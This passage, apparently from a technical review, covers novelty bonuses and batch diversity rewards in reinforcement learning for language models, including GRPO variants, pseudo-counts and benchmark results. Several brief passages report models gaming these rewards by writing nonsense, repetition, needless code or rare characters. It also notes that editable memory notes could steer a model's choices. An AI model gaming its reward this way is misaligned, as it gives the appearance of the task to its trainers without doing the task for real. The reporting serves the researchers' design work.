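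Common training software computes this penalty over a few texts at a time, often all from one domain such as computer code. The router then has to spread the fragments of each text evenly across the experts. When Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over a large mixed batch, the router began to choose experts by domain. On maths texts, many experts handled more than 20% of the selections, whereas none had exceeded 15% before. Here the researchers wanted the router to follow cues, and the models predicted text better as a result.

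A larger batch also gives more accurate shares, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers computed the penalty on a random sample of the mixed batch no larger than the original small batches. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.041 with this sample, 8.038 with the whole mixed batch and 8.167 with the small unmixed batches, so nearly all of the gain came from mixing texts. The penalty acts on routing inside the model, so this is only an analogy for rewards on answers, but in both cases a mixed batch constrains only the overall shares.

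### How to test for reliance on cues

A developer can test a trained model by giving it the same prompt many times in separate sessions, as Vo and colleagues did. The developer can then repeat the test with versions of the prompt that differ in irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, the names in a story or the date.

Suppose there are 20 versions and 100 sessions for each. A model that randomises evenly gives A about half the time on every version, with a typical sampling error of 5 percentage points. A model that relies entirely on cues gives only A on some versions and only B on others. For anything in between, the total variation splits into two parts:

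p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

Here p is the probability of A on one version and p̄ is its average over all versions. The first term on the right measures randomness within a prompt, and the second measures dependence on the details. If p is 0.8 on half of the versions and 0.2 on the rest, the equation gives 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09, so the details account for 36% of the variation. Sampling error makes the measured variance of p somewhat too large, so the developer should subtract the expected excess.

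Anschel and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they shuffled their list of countries. Gemini then chose Germany much less often, which suggests that its choice depended partly on the order.

The test can detect only cues that the developer thinks to vary. It should also use the sampling settings that users will get. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable next word fragment, so a model that gives A a 51% probability and B 49% would answer A every time.

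The developer can test whether a model takes turns by repeating the question within one conversation and checking whether the answers are spread more evenly than chance would explain. Thirty fair draws from ten digits produce exactly three of each digit only about four times in a million, so a model that regularly does this is using its earlier answers to choose later ones.

### Models that remember earlier sessions

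Some AI assistants carry saved notes or past conversations into new sessions, which may give a model the record it lacked during training. Within a conversation, a model's earlier replies affect what it does later. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested this by replacing the earlier replies with neutral text. The effect was almost the same when the replacement text was short (0.069) as when it matched the original length (0.068), so a shorter conversation does not explain it. Saved notes reach the model through the same input, so they probably have a similar effect across sessions, although this is an inference from behaviour within one conversation.

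A model that learned to randomise without a record of its past answers might start taking turns once it has one, answering B today because its notes show that it answered A yesterday. Its training would not have discouraged this.

The simplest precaution is to withhold the record whenever the choice should be random. A developer could also include records in training, by putting an example record in the prompt and sampling a whole rollout group from that prompt. Using the record to pick an answer then earns no extra reward, for the same reason that following a cue earns none within a group on one prompt. The developer would have to vary the records widely, because the model could still react to an unfamiliar one. If the reward instead depends on the mix of choices across successive sessions, and the model can see its earlier choices, training favours taking turns and may also give the model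 a reason to plan for later sessions.

Visible records also create a security problem. SOFE's agents followed false counts as readily as true ones. If a model balances its choices against saved notes, anyone who can edit the notes can influence its next choice.

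## What do count-based novelty bonuses teach?

The usual count-based bonus for reaching a state, or giving an answer, is β/√N, where N is the number of visits, including the current one, and β sets the strength. With β = 1, the bonus falls as follows:

| Visits (N) | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

A hundred visits to one state earn 18.6 in total, while one visit to each of a hundred states earns 100.

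The bonus uses a square root because the average of N noisy measurements has a typical error proportional to 1/√N. It therefore favours each option in proportion to how little the agent knows about it. A bonus that shrinks faster can stop exploration too soon. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus limited to a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal learning, as *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* recounts.

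Suppose again that answer A is worth 1.0 and answer B 0.8, and that the agent always gives the answer with the higher total of reward and bonus. It gives B only while B's bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.2. It gives B 10 times in 100 rounds, 18 times in 1,000 rounds and 22 times in 10,000 rounds, and never more than 24 times however long training lasts. By contrast, the batch penalty in the earlier example kept B at 40% of the answers for as long as training continued.

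The classic upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) summarises, gives each option a bonus of √(2 log t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the option has been tried. The bonus grows slowly while an option goes untried, so the agent keeps retrying it, but less and less often.

### How pseudo-counts work

A pseudo-count, the substitute for exact counts in video games, infers the number of visits from a predictor, a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the predictor has learned from that one sighting. If the predictor were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ observations, then

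ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if a screen has appeared twice in 100 observations, a predictor that records frequencies gives it a probability of 0.02, which rises to 3/101 after one more sighting, and the formula returns exactly 2. A predictor that generalises across similar screens can give a useful count even for a new screen. If the new screen resembles familiar ones, its probability might start at 0.0100 and rise only to 0.0109 after the first sighting. The formula then gives about 11, so the agent gets a much smaller bonus than it would for a screen unlike any it had seen.

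In 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many traps and very few rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero on average and never saw most of the first level's 24 rooms. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), an agent learned within 50 million frames to move reliably through 15 of them, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Adding the bonus to a different learning algorithm, trained on 60 Atari games, reduced the number of games in which the agent did little better than random play from 15 to 10.

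### What remains when the bonus has faded

The bonus changes which experiences the agent has, and the task reward then determines which of them it learns to repeat. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives an example from a task with a small penalty and a distant goal. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that could have taught them to seek it. Agents with a bonus reached it within the first few thousand steps. One of the two bonuses tested was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it did not work just by cancelling the penalty.

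Designers usually want the bonus to disappear after that. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Some methods also reduce the bonus's weight on a schedule. *RLeXplore* (2024), a library of exploration methods by Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, multiplies the weight by a constant factor slightly below 1 at every step.

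An agent could still have a habit of seeking novelty after the bonus is removed. Further training on the task reward alone discourages exploration that lowers that reward, but not exploration that leaves it unchanged. Training may also stop before it has removed a habit that lowers the reward. If the agent can see its visit counts, it may keep seeking whatever they mark as new.

The closest evidence on persistence comes from Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They trained "explorer" language models on maths problems with a novelty bonus for correct solutions. They then trained a separate student model to imitate the shortest valid solution to each problem, using up to 500 solutions in total. The student's remaining training rewarded only correctness. After four rounds of this, the student's solutions used nearly as wide a range of reasoning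 strategies as the explorers', but their wording had become less varied from round to round.

The different strategies therefore survived without a bonus, but this is evidence that discoveries persist more than that curiosity does. The student never received the bonus and learned only from selected solutions, so it had little chance of picking up a general tendency to seek novelty from the explorers. A more direct test would train a model with a bonus, continue training it without the bonus, and then check whether it explores unfamiliar tasks more than a model never trained with one.

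### Attraction to noise

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random images. An agent with a novelty bonus may stop to watch, because the next image is always new to it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The problem of irreducible noise is worst for prediction-error bonuses, which reward the agent according to how badly a model predicts what the agent will see next. In most places the error shrinks as the model learns, but it stays high for random events such as fair coin flips. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) describes how such agents get trapped, and Yuan and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found that curiosity-driven methods fail in environments with irreducible noise.

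Counts partly protect an agent from being drawn to random events. After 100 flips of a coin, each side has come up about 50 times and the bonus has fallen to about 0.14. But a television that picks from a million images will rarely repeat one in a thousand viewings, so nearly every viewing earns the full bonus. A pseudo-count helps here only if its predictor treats the images as similar.

Even noise with few outcomes can be attractive when the alternative is duller. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

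- **Inspection** tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display.
- **Play** leaves the display on. It shows a digit that the agent controls and a random colour, according to a rule that the agent already knows.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Inspection is more informative because the agent can work out how the display would have behaved, whereas an alarm could still sound after any amount of silence.

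A pseudo-count bonus still rewards play more than inspection. For every time limit of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, whose count rises quickly, while the display spreads visits over four observations. Over 10,000 steps, inspection earns about 200 and play can earn about 370. Both averages are only a few hundredths per step and tend to zero, so a designer who scores the long-run average finds no difference between any two policies. As the bonus fades, the incentive to play weakens but does not reverse. A task reward of 0.02 per step for inspecting would outweigh the difference over 10,000 steps.

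Rewards for surprise don't weaken in this way, because each random colour is as surprising as the last. Viteri and colleagues prove that such rewards favour play however heavily the designer discounts later rewards. A reward for information gain, which pays for changes in the agent's beliefs about the alarm, favours inspection at every discount and every finite time limit. They also examine entropy maximisation, the goal of spreading visits evenly over states. In a separate three-state task, every optimal policy for that goal goes to an uninformative random state and stays there.

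These proofs concern policies that maximise the bonus exactly, without any task reward. Training rarely reaches that maximum, and an agent may learn something useful along the way.

Language models are themselves a source of noise, because they can always produce strange text. Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving a bonus to all solutions made training unstable, because a model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. They therefore gave the bonus only to correct solutions. Another remedy is to count something with few possible values, such as the final answer to a maths question.

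### Counting answers over all of training or within a batch

Song and colleagues counted final answers because exact counts were practical. Even after many samples, their models had given fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

Count-based novelty bonuses are meant to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing what a model tries. Ordinary GRPO training at first solved more of the training questions than the same number of samples from the original model, but it ended up solving fewer. It also reduced the variety of answers to questions the model had never solved. All the answers to such a question earn zero, so GRPO learns nothing from them directly. The loss of variety must have spread from the questions the model could solve.

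The usual measure of this problem is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose one model solves each of two questions half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 32 tries, the first model almost certainly solves both questions, while the second still solves only one. To estimate pass@k for one question from n samples of which c are right, researchers compute

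1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Song and colleagues compared four additions to GRPO. Each adds a term c·b to an answer's advantage, where c is 0.1 for one model and 0.2 for the other, and b is one of the following:

- **History bonus:** b = min{1, √(1/N)}, the bonus described earlier.
- **History bonus minus batch mean:** the same, less the average bonus of the other answers in the batch.
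- **History bonus minus constant:** the same, less a fixed b₀. With b₀ = 0.5, the term is positive for answers given fewer than four times and negative for those given more than four times.
- **Batch penalty:** b = −(number of other matching answers in the batch)/n.

The bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the division can't inflate a small bonus. For the history bonus, the researchers also leave the final answer out of the update and train only on the reasoning before it. Otherwise a model could collect the bonus by attaching an odd answer to its usual reasoning.

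They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, each on two sets of questions: 7,500 relatively easy ones from MATH and 3,840 harder ones from DAPO. The model gave eight answers to each question in a batch. They tested the models on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems. The results below were measured at the end of training and averaged over three training runs. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32, in per cent.

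| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| History bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| History bonus minus batch mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| History bonus minus constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
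| Batch penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The history bonus minus a constant has the best pass@1 in three of the four settings, and the batch penalty has the best pass@32 in three of the four. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest contrast is for Qwen trained on MATH, where pass@32 was 61.0% with the batch penalty (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 57.8% with the history bonus minus a constant (standard deviation 0.7 points).

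The batch penalty helps partly by slowing a late decline in pass@32. With Llama on DAPO, plain GRPO peaked at 47.4%, the highest of any method in that setting, but ended at 36.2%. With the batch penalty, pass@32 fell from a peak of 46.9% to 41.0%.

The plain history bonus helped Llama but left Qwen slightly worse than GRPO at pass@1. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes the model revisit wrong answers too often. A second visit can reveal something new in a noisy game, but repeating a wrong answer to a maths question does not. Subtracting a constant from the bonus improved results. This does not change the average direction of the update, so the improvement probably comes from the behaviour of individual updates, or from the rule that switches the bonus off when every answer in the batch is correct.

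### Why the two methods differ at test time

The history bonus serves the traditional aim of exploration, which is to find the best answer and then give it. By the final step on the DAPO questions, a model has given about 370 answers to each question. If one answer makes up half of these, its history bonus has fallen from 1 to about 0.07. Under the batch penalty, an answer that fills half of a batch loses 3/8 in the last step just as in the first, so the finished model's probabilities retain more variety.

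This variety appeared mainly on questions the model had not solved. On solved questions, the batch penalty and plain GRPO both produced about 2.28 different answers per batch of eight. On unsolved questions, the batch penalty produced more. With c at 0.2, an answer that fills the whole batch loses 0.175, while the GRPO advantage for a correct answer is typically around 1, so the penalty rarely moves a model away from a correct answer. When no answer has earned a reward yet, the penalty spreads the model's guesses over more possibilities.

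Song and colleagues also tried a bonus of 1 for each answer that was unique in its batch, but it brought no meaningful improvement. The penalty is smaller for an answer that appears three times than for one that appears six times. The uniqueness bonus treats the two alike, which may be why it was less effective.

Counting answers also has a theoretical limit. Song and colleagues model each line of reasoning as one of K options that lead to only m different answers. They prove that counting answers doesn't help in the worst case if the model learns about each line of reasoning separately. It helps when learning from one line carries over to others with the same answer. The total loss over T rounds then grows with √(mT log T), so it depends on the number of answers, m, rather than the much larger number of lines of reasoning, K.

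### Later methods for language models

Two very different solutions can reach the same final answer, so counting answers can miss variety in the reasoning. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how often the reasoning itself has occurred. Each time a piece of reasoning occurs, the method labels it with 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains a small network to predict them. The network's best prediction for each value is the average of the labels it has seen for similar text. After one occurrence, each average is +1 or −1. Over n occurrences, the random signs tend to cancel, and the square of each average is 1/n on average. The mean of the network's 20 squared outputs therefore estimates 1/n without any stored counts.

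Adding this bonus to GRPO raised the average pass@k on six maths benchmarks from 65.8% to 67.4%, with k varying from 8 to 256. The average accuracy of single answers rose from 40.5% to 42.2%. The researchers had to filter the bonus because models could otherwise earn it with repetition, needless computer code or rare characters.

Methods from 2026 differ mainly in what they compare a solution with, and therefore in how long the bonus lasts. *ExTra* (2026) compares a solution with only the six most recent correct solutions to the same problem. An approach can become novel again once it is no longer among those six, so the bonus need not run out the way a bonus based on counts over all of training does. A model could therefore keep earning the bonus by cycling through old approaches.

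*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty against a frozen earlier version of the model and gives a bonus only to correct solutions. It also compares the scores of the correct solutions in a group, so the bonus still depends on the batch. But the frozen model doesn't change, so a kind of solution does not lose its novelty merely because the model being trained has used it often. The pressure to differ from the frozen model can therefore last throughout training. The bonus is capped at 20% of the reward for a correct answer.

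A novelty bonus can also fade too early. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) trains agents that work with images and text, using a curiosity reward that it periodically resets. Without the resets, the agents learned reasonably well at first but fell behind later. Weights of 0.1 to 0.3 on the curiosity reward worked best, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agents from the task.

Two results from 2026 are reasons not to add a novelty bonus by default. Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding their bonus directly to a small Qwen model's training increased variety but lowered average maths accuracy from 45.6% to 45.1%. Models trained with the same approach also scored lower than the original model on tests of general abilities. Using separate explorers avoided this damage.

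*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. The agent received an extra reward of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It solved more new problems when trained on the task reward alone than when trained with the bonus. The original model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus could add little variety.

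## What do batch diversity rewards teach a language model?

The simplest test of a batch diversity reward is to ask a model to pick from a list of equally good items. It should pick each item equally often. Anschel and colleagues trained models on this task with their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), which is GRPO with the batch reward from the first worked example. A valid answer earns 1 − (f − 1/L), where f is its share of the group's valid answers and L is the number of options. An invalid answer earns −1.

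### Choosing evenly from a list

Suppose the list has four items, A to D, and the model answers eight times. The table shows two possible groups, one of which contains an invalid answer.

| Answer | First group: count | Reward | Advantage | Second group: count | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.68 | +0.14 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.96 |
| B | 2 | 0.96 | +0.59 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
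| C | 1 | 1.11 | +0.82 | 1 | 1.13 | +1.35 |
| D | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1.13 | +1.35 |
| Invalid | 1 | −1.00 | −2.56 | 0 | – | – |

In the first group, the invalid answer lowers the mean so much that even the overused A gets a positive advantage. Training therefore mostly removes invalid answers at first, and evens out the valid ones once invalid answers are rare. The first group doesn't directly make D more likely, because the model never gave that answer. An option that the model almost never picks can go a long time before it is first rewarded.

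Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on random lists of 4 to 12 items. They then tested the models on ten lists of eight items from categories not in the training data, such as planets and musical instruments, and ran each prompt 100 times. They measured how uneven the choices were by their Jensen–Shannon divergence from a uniform distribution, which is 0 for an even split and about 0.50 for a model that always picks the same item.

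The average divergence fell from 0.31 to 0.09 for the smaller model and from 0.43 to 0.06 for the larger one. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 scored between 0.30 and 0.37. Before training, the larger Qwen model chose the same planet all 100 times. Afterwards, its two most common choices each made up 22% of its answers, compared with 12.5% for an even split. Since the prompts were identical, the model could not have produced this spread by following cues in them.

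The choice is still not quite uniform. A uniformly random chooser would score about 0.01 over 100 draws, so chance does not explain the remaining 0.06. Results also varied by list. The smaller model still gave its two favourites 70% of the time when asked to choose a colour, and its divergence was 0.22.

### From lists to open prompts

The training carried over to prompts without a list. Anschel and colleagues asked the models for an item from each of ten categories, such as cities, celebrities and films, 500 times per category. The larger model gave an average of 147 different answers per category, up from 24 before training, and the smaller one gave 112, up from 29. These counts do not measure how evenly the models spread their answers.

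Creative writing also became more varied, although the training data contained only lists. The researchers gave the larger model eight writing prompts, 100 times each, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning and in wording. To compare meanings, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance in meaning rose from 0.20 to 0.41, and the average wording score, which is higher when outputs share less wording, rose from 0.54 to 0.82. These averages are from the paper's table and match its rows, but the paper's text gives different ones. Distance in meaning increased most for one-sentence pitches for a new fruit, from 0.01 to 0.44, and least for poems, from 0.17 to 0.20.

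Neither score measures the quality of the writing. One of the ten two-line dialogues that Anschel and colleagues print from the trained model opens with the garbled question "Did you how was your day?"

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, also increases variety, but training did more than reproduce the effect of a higher temperature. When the researchers compared the models at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3, the trained model's writing was more varied at any given level of accuracy on maths problems.

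### How to tell whether two texts differ

GAPO's reward suits tasks where all valid answers are equally good and a program can easily recognise when two are the same. Neither is true of essays or mathematical reasoning, so later methods need a way to measure how much answers differ and combine that with a measure of their quality.

Comparing wording takes little compute, but two versions of the same joke can share few words. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent in meaning or not. Their method, Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), scores each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that the classifier labels as different from it. Suppose that two of four jokes about programming use the double meaning of "bug". Those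 two each score 2/3, because each differs from two of the other three jokes. The other two jokes each differ from all three others and score 1.

To check whether the classifier was necessary, the researchers replaced it with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. They tested both versions on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts that a model answers ten times each. The model trained with the sequence count gave 3.59 distinct answers per prompt, while the model trained with the classifier gave 5.49. On competition maths, training with the sequence count made single answers slightly less accurate than plain GRPO did, because the model learned to game the count.

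Other methods measure difference in other ways:

- A different team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, compares embeddings, which gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no.
- Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use a small language model to sort the answers to a maths problem by reasoning strategy, with instructions to ignore tone and phrasing.
- Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simulated grids of rooms, and treated two runs as different if they visited different sets of rooms.
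- *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* compares the names of characters as well as genre, style and tone. It uses measures of wording and meaning only for testing, because a model could game them during training.

### How to combine difference with quality

Darling multiplies the two scores, so an unusual answer earns little if it is bad. Li and colleagues also tried putting the scores on the same scale and adding them, which gave similar results. The model gave 5.23 distinct answers per prompt with addition and 5.49 with multiplication.

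Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a less obvious choice that mattered much more. When the researchers put the division back, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35. They explain that quality scores for open-ended answers are noisy and often close together, so the division magnifies meaningless differences.

SetPO instead adds a separate credit for diversity to each answer's advantage. It calculates the credit in three steps:

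1. Find how crowded each answer is, m, which is its average similarity to the other answers in the group.
2. Score the whole group as the average of −log(1 + m), so that a less crowded group scores higher.
3. Credit each answer with the group's score minus the score that the group would have without it.

For example, suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is completely different. The group scores −0.38. It would score −0.27 without one of the identical answers and −0.69 without the different one. Each identical answer therefore gets a credit of −0.11, and the different one gets +0.31.

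Polychromic objectives score sets of answers. Hamid and colleagues multiply the average reward of a set by the share of its members that are distinct, and give every member the same credit. Poly-EPO adapts this to language models. It samples several answers to a problem and forms smaller sets from them. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

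This can favour a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong and uses a new one. If the answers are scored in sets of four, a set with only correct answers scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and a set that includes the wrong answer scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.06 and each correct answer about −0.01. Orney and colleagues intend this effect because they want the model to keep developing a promising approach that has not yet succeeded.

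### How much variety do these methods add?

The next table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench. The third and fourth rows come from experiments by Gao and colleagues, who multiplied each answer's quality score by 1 + 2D, where D is the answer's average distance from the others in its group. They trained one set of models with GRPO and another with a corrected version called Team-GRPO.

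| Training | Model | Before training | After training on quality alone | After training with a diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darling | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Darling | Llama, 70 billion | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Distance reward, GRPO | Qwen, 9 billion | 4.33 | – | 3.51 |
| Distance reward, Team-GRPO | Qwen, 9 billion | 4.33 | – | 4.55 |

For the smaller models, Darling mainly prevented a loss of variety. Ordinary training for quality cut the variety of the 8-billion-parameter model's outputs by more than half, while training with Darling kept it close to the original level. Only the 70-billion-parameter model became much more varied than it was before training.

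One weakness of the Darling results is that the classifier in Darling's reward learned from the same human labels as the classifier NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers, so the reward and the test are closely related. Gao and colleagues checked their own results with an unrelated language model as the judge. With groups of eight, this judge counted 1.34 more distinct answers under Team-GRPO than under GRPO.

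The SetPO paper reports results on the Countdown task, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With seven answers per problem in training, the model found at least two different correct solutions to 351 problems under plain GRPO and 415 under SetPO. On those problems, it found an average of 2.3 different solutions under GRPO and 3.5 under SetPO.

Orney and colleagues compared Poly-EPO with a simpler method that gives each answer a bonus, which is larger when fewer answers in the group use the same strategy. Both methods used the same judge to identify strategies. The average number of strategies among correct answers rose steadily during training with Poly-EPO but stayed about level with the simpler method. On test problems, the model trained with the simpler method did worse than the original model when each had 32 or more attempts, as did a model trained with plain GRPO.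 Poly-EPO improved the chance of solving a problem given many attempts by up to 20%.

Orney and colleagues explain why the simple bonus matters less over time. An incorrect answer gets a positive advantage only if its bonus exceeds the group's average reward, and that average rises as the model improves. If the bonus is at most 0.5 and the model is right more than half the time, a wrong answer cannot get a positive advantage, however original it is.

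The earlier grid-world experiments support the same conclusion, but they are only indirect evidence about language models because they used small networks that control an agent. Hamid and colleagues trained on 50 combinations of layout and instruction for each type of task. On tasks that involved picking up an object, the polychromic method succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the better of two standard algorithms and 56.0% for that algorithm with a count-based bonus. The algorithm with the bonus did slightly better than the polychromic method on two of the five types of task. The polychromic agents did better than the others when the researchers moved the starting point to another room. On tasks that required going to an object, they succeeded from 60.6% of the new starting points, compared with 41.3% for the best of the other methods. Having learned varied behaviour probably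 helped, because the route that had worked in training no longer did.

### Scoring sets of images

Image generators have the same problem, because a reward for single images can push every image towards the same look. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the two sets' statistics on features that an image-recognition network extracts. It rises if the generated images are unrealistic or too alike, so a lower FID is better.

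FID normally requires about 50,000 images and produces one score for the whole set, which makes it hard to tell which images helped. The researchers got around this by generating a large reference set once and then replacing a random 1% of it with new images of the same classes. The reward for the new images was the negative of the updated set's FID. The researchers regenerated the reference set from time to time as the model changed.

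After 450 steps of training on FID, the SiT model's FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. Training with a single-image reward instead raised it to 34.26 and produced nearly uniform images with strange rainbow patterns. The comparison is extreme because the researchers continued training until each reward stopped rising. Training on FID should also be expected to improve FID. But a similar measure based on a different network, which was not used in the reward, fell from 230 to 165, so the improvement was not specific to the features used in training.

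This reward favours the variety found in real photographs, where some kinds of image are more common than others, rather than the even spread that GAPO's reward favours.

### Does a diversity reward change the optimal policy?

Some researchers claim that a diversity term guides training without changing which policy is best. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, say this of a reward that is a weighted sum of accuracy and diversity. They cite a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about "reward shaping", the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. (Their diversity score measures variety within one answer, so it is not a batch reward, but the claim would be equally important for one.)

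The theorem covers only potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode these terms cancel in pairs. If the potential at the end is zero, all that remains is −Φ(start). The policy cannot influence where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

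When a model's whole answer counts as one action, the starting state is the prompt, so a potential-based term would have to add the same amount to the reward for every answer to that prompt. A diversity term is meant to reward different answers differently, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the earlier example with answers worth 1.0 and 0.8, the best policy always gave the better answer without the penalty, but only 55% of the time with it.

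Gao and colleagues calculated how far the bonus moves the optimum, then tested the prediction by training a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer earned a bonus equal to the share of the other answers in its group that differed from it. The best policy without the bonus always chooses the first option, but with the bonus it chooses the four options about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time. The researchers varied the bonus and the algorithm across runs. In all 12 runs for which they had an exact formula, the model ended very close to the predicted policy.

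A polychromic objective can even make it optimal to be wrong some of the time. Suppose that a problem has one correct strategy and one incorrect strategy, that training scores sets of four answers, and that the model uses the correct strategy with probability y. The expected score of a set is

y/2 − y⁴/4,

which is highest when y is about 0.79. The best policy for this objective therefore gets the problem wrong about a fifth of the time. The effect weakens when a problem has many correct strategies, since the model can then be varied without being wrong.

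The diversity term is often small enough that the best policy still never gives a wrong answer, and the term affects only how the model divides its answers among acceptable ones. Under GAPO's reward, for example, a valid answer always earns at least 1/L and an invalid one always earns −1, so variety can never make up for an invalid answer.

Designers should want a diversity reward to change the optimal policy. A reward that left it unchanged could help the model explore during training, but it would not create lasting pressure for the finished model to vary its answers.

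### How GRPO weakens the reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which removes part of a diversity bonus. In a group of two, both answers earn the bonus if they differ, and neither does if they match. The two bonuses are always equal, so subtracting the mean cancels them and the model learns nothing about diversity, however large the bonus is.

For bonuses that depend on comparing answers in pairs, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps only a fraction

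(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of the bonus's proper weight, where K is the size of the group. By "proper weight" they mean the weight it would have if training maximised the group's average reward. The fraction is zero for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. In the example with four options, GRPO without division by the standard deviation settles on the first option 100%, 88% and 79% of the time for these three group sizes, when the best share is 54%.

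This weakening should matter less for GAPO's main task, where all the valid options are worth the same and even a weak incentive leads to an even split. It matters more when quality and variety conflict, or when the model has to match a target that is not uniform. Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, and rewarded it for matching that country's real distribution of answers. With groups of two, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With groups of eight, the error after training was still 0.18.

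Team-GRPO corrects the problem by crediting each answer with what it adds to the group, much as SetPO does. For each answer, it compares the group's total reward with the total that the other answers would earn without that answer. The error on the survey questions fell to about 0.08 for every group size tested. For simple bonuses, a designer can get the same result from GRPO by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. This scaling does not work for groups of two, or for rewards like Darling's that multiply diversity by quality.

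### How reliable are the effects?

Batch diversity rewards most dependably teach a model to choose almost uniformly from a list, because nothing in the task discourages it, although the direct evidence comes from one family of models. The rewards have also produced a wider range of answers to open prompts, in several models and with several measures of difference. This second effect depends on details such as group size and the division by the standard deviation, and the wrong settings can leave a model less varied than before.

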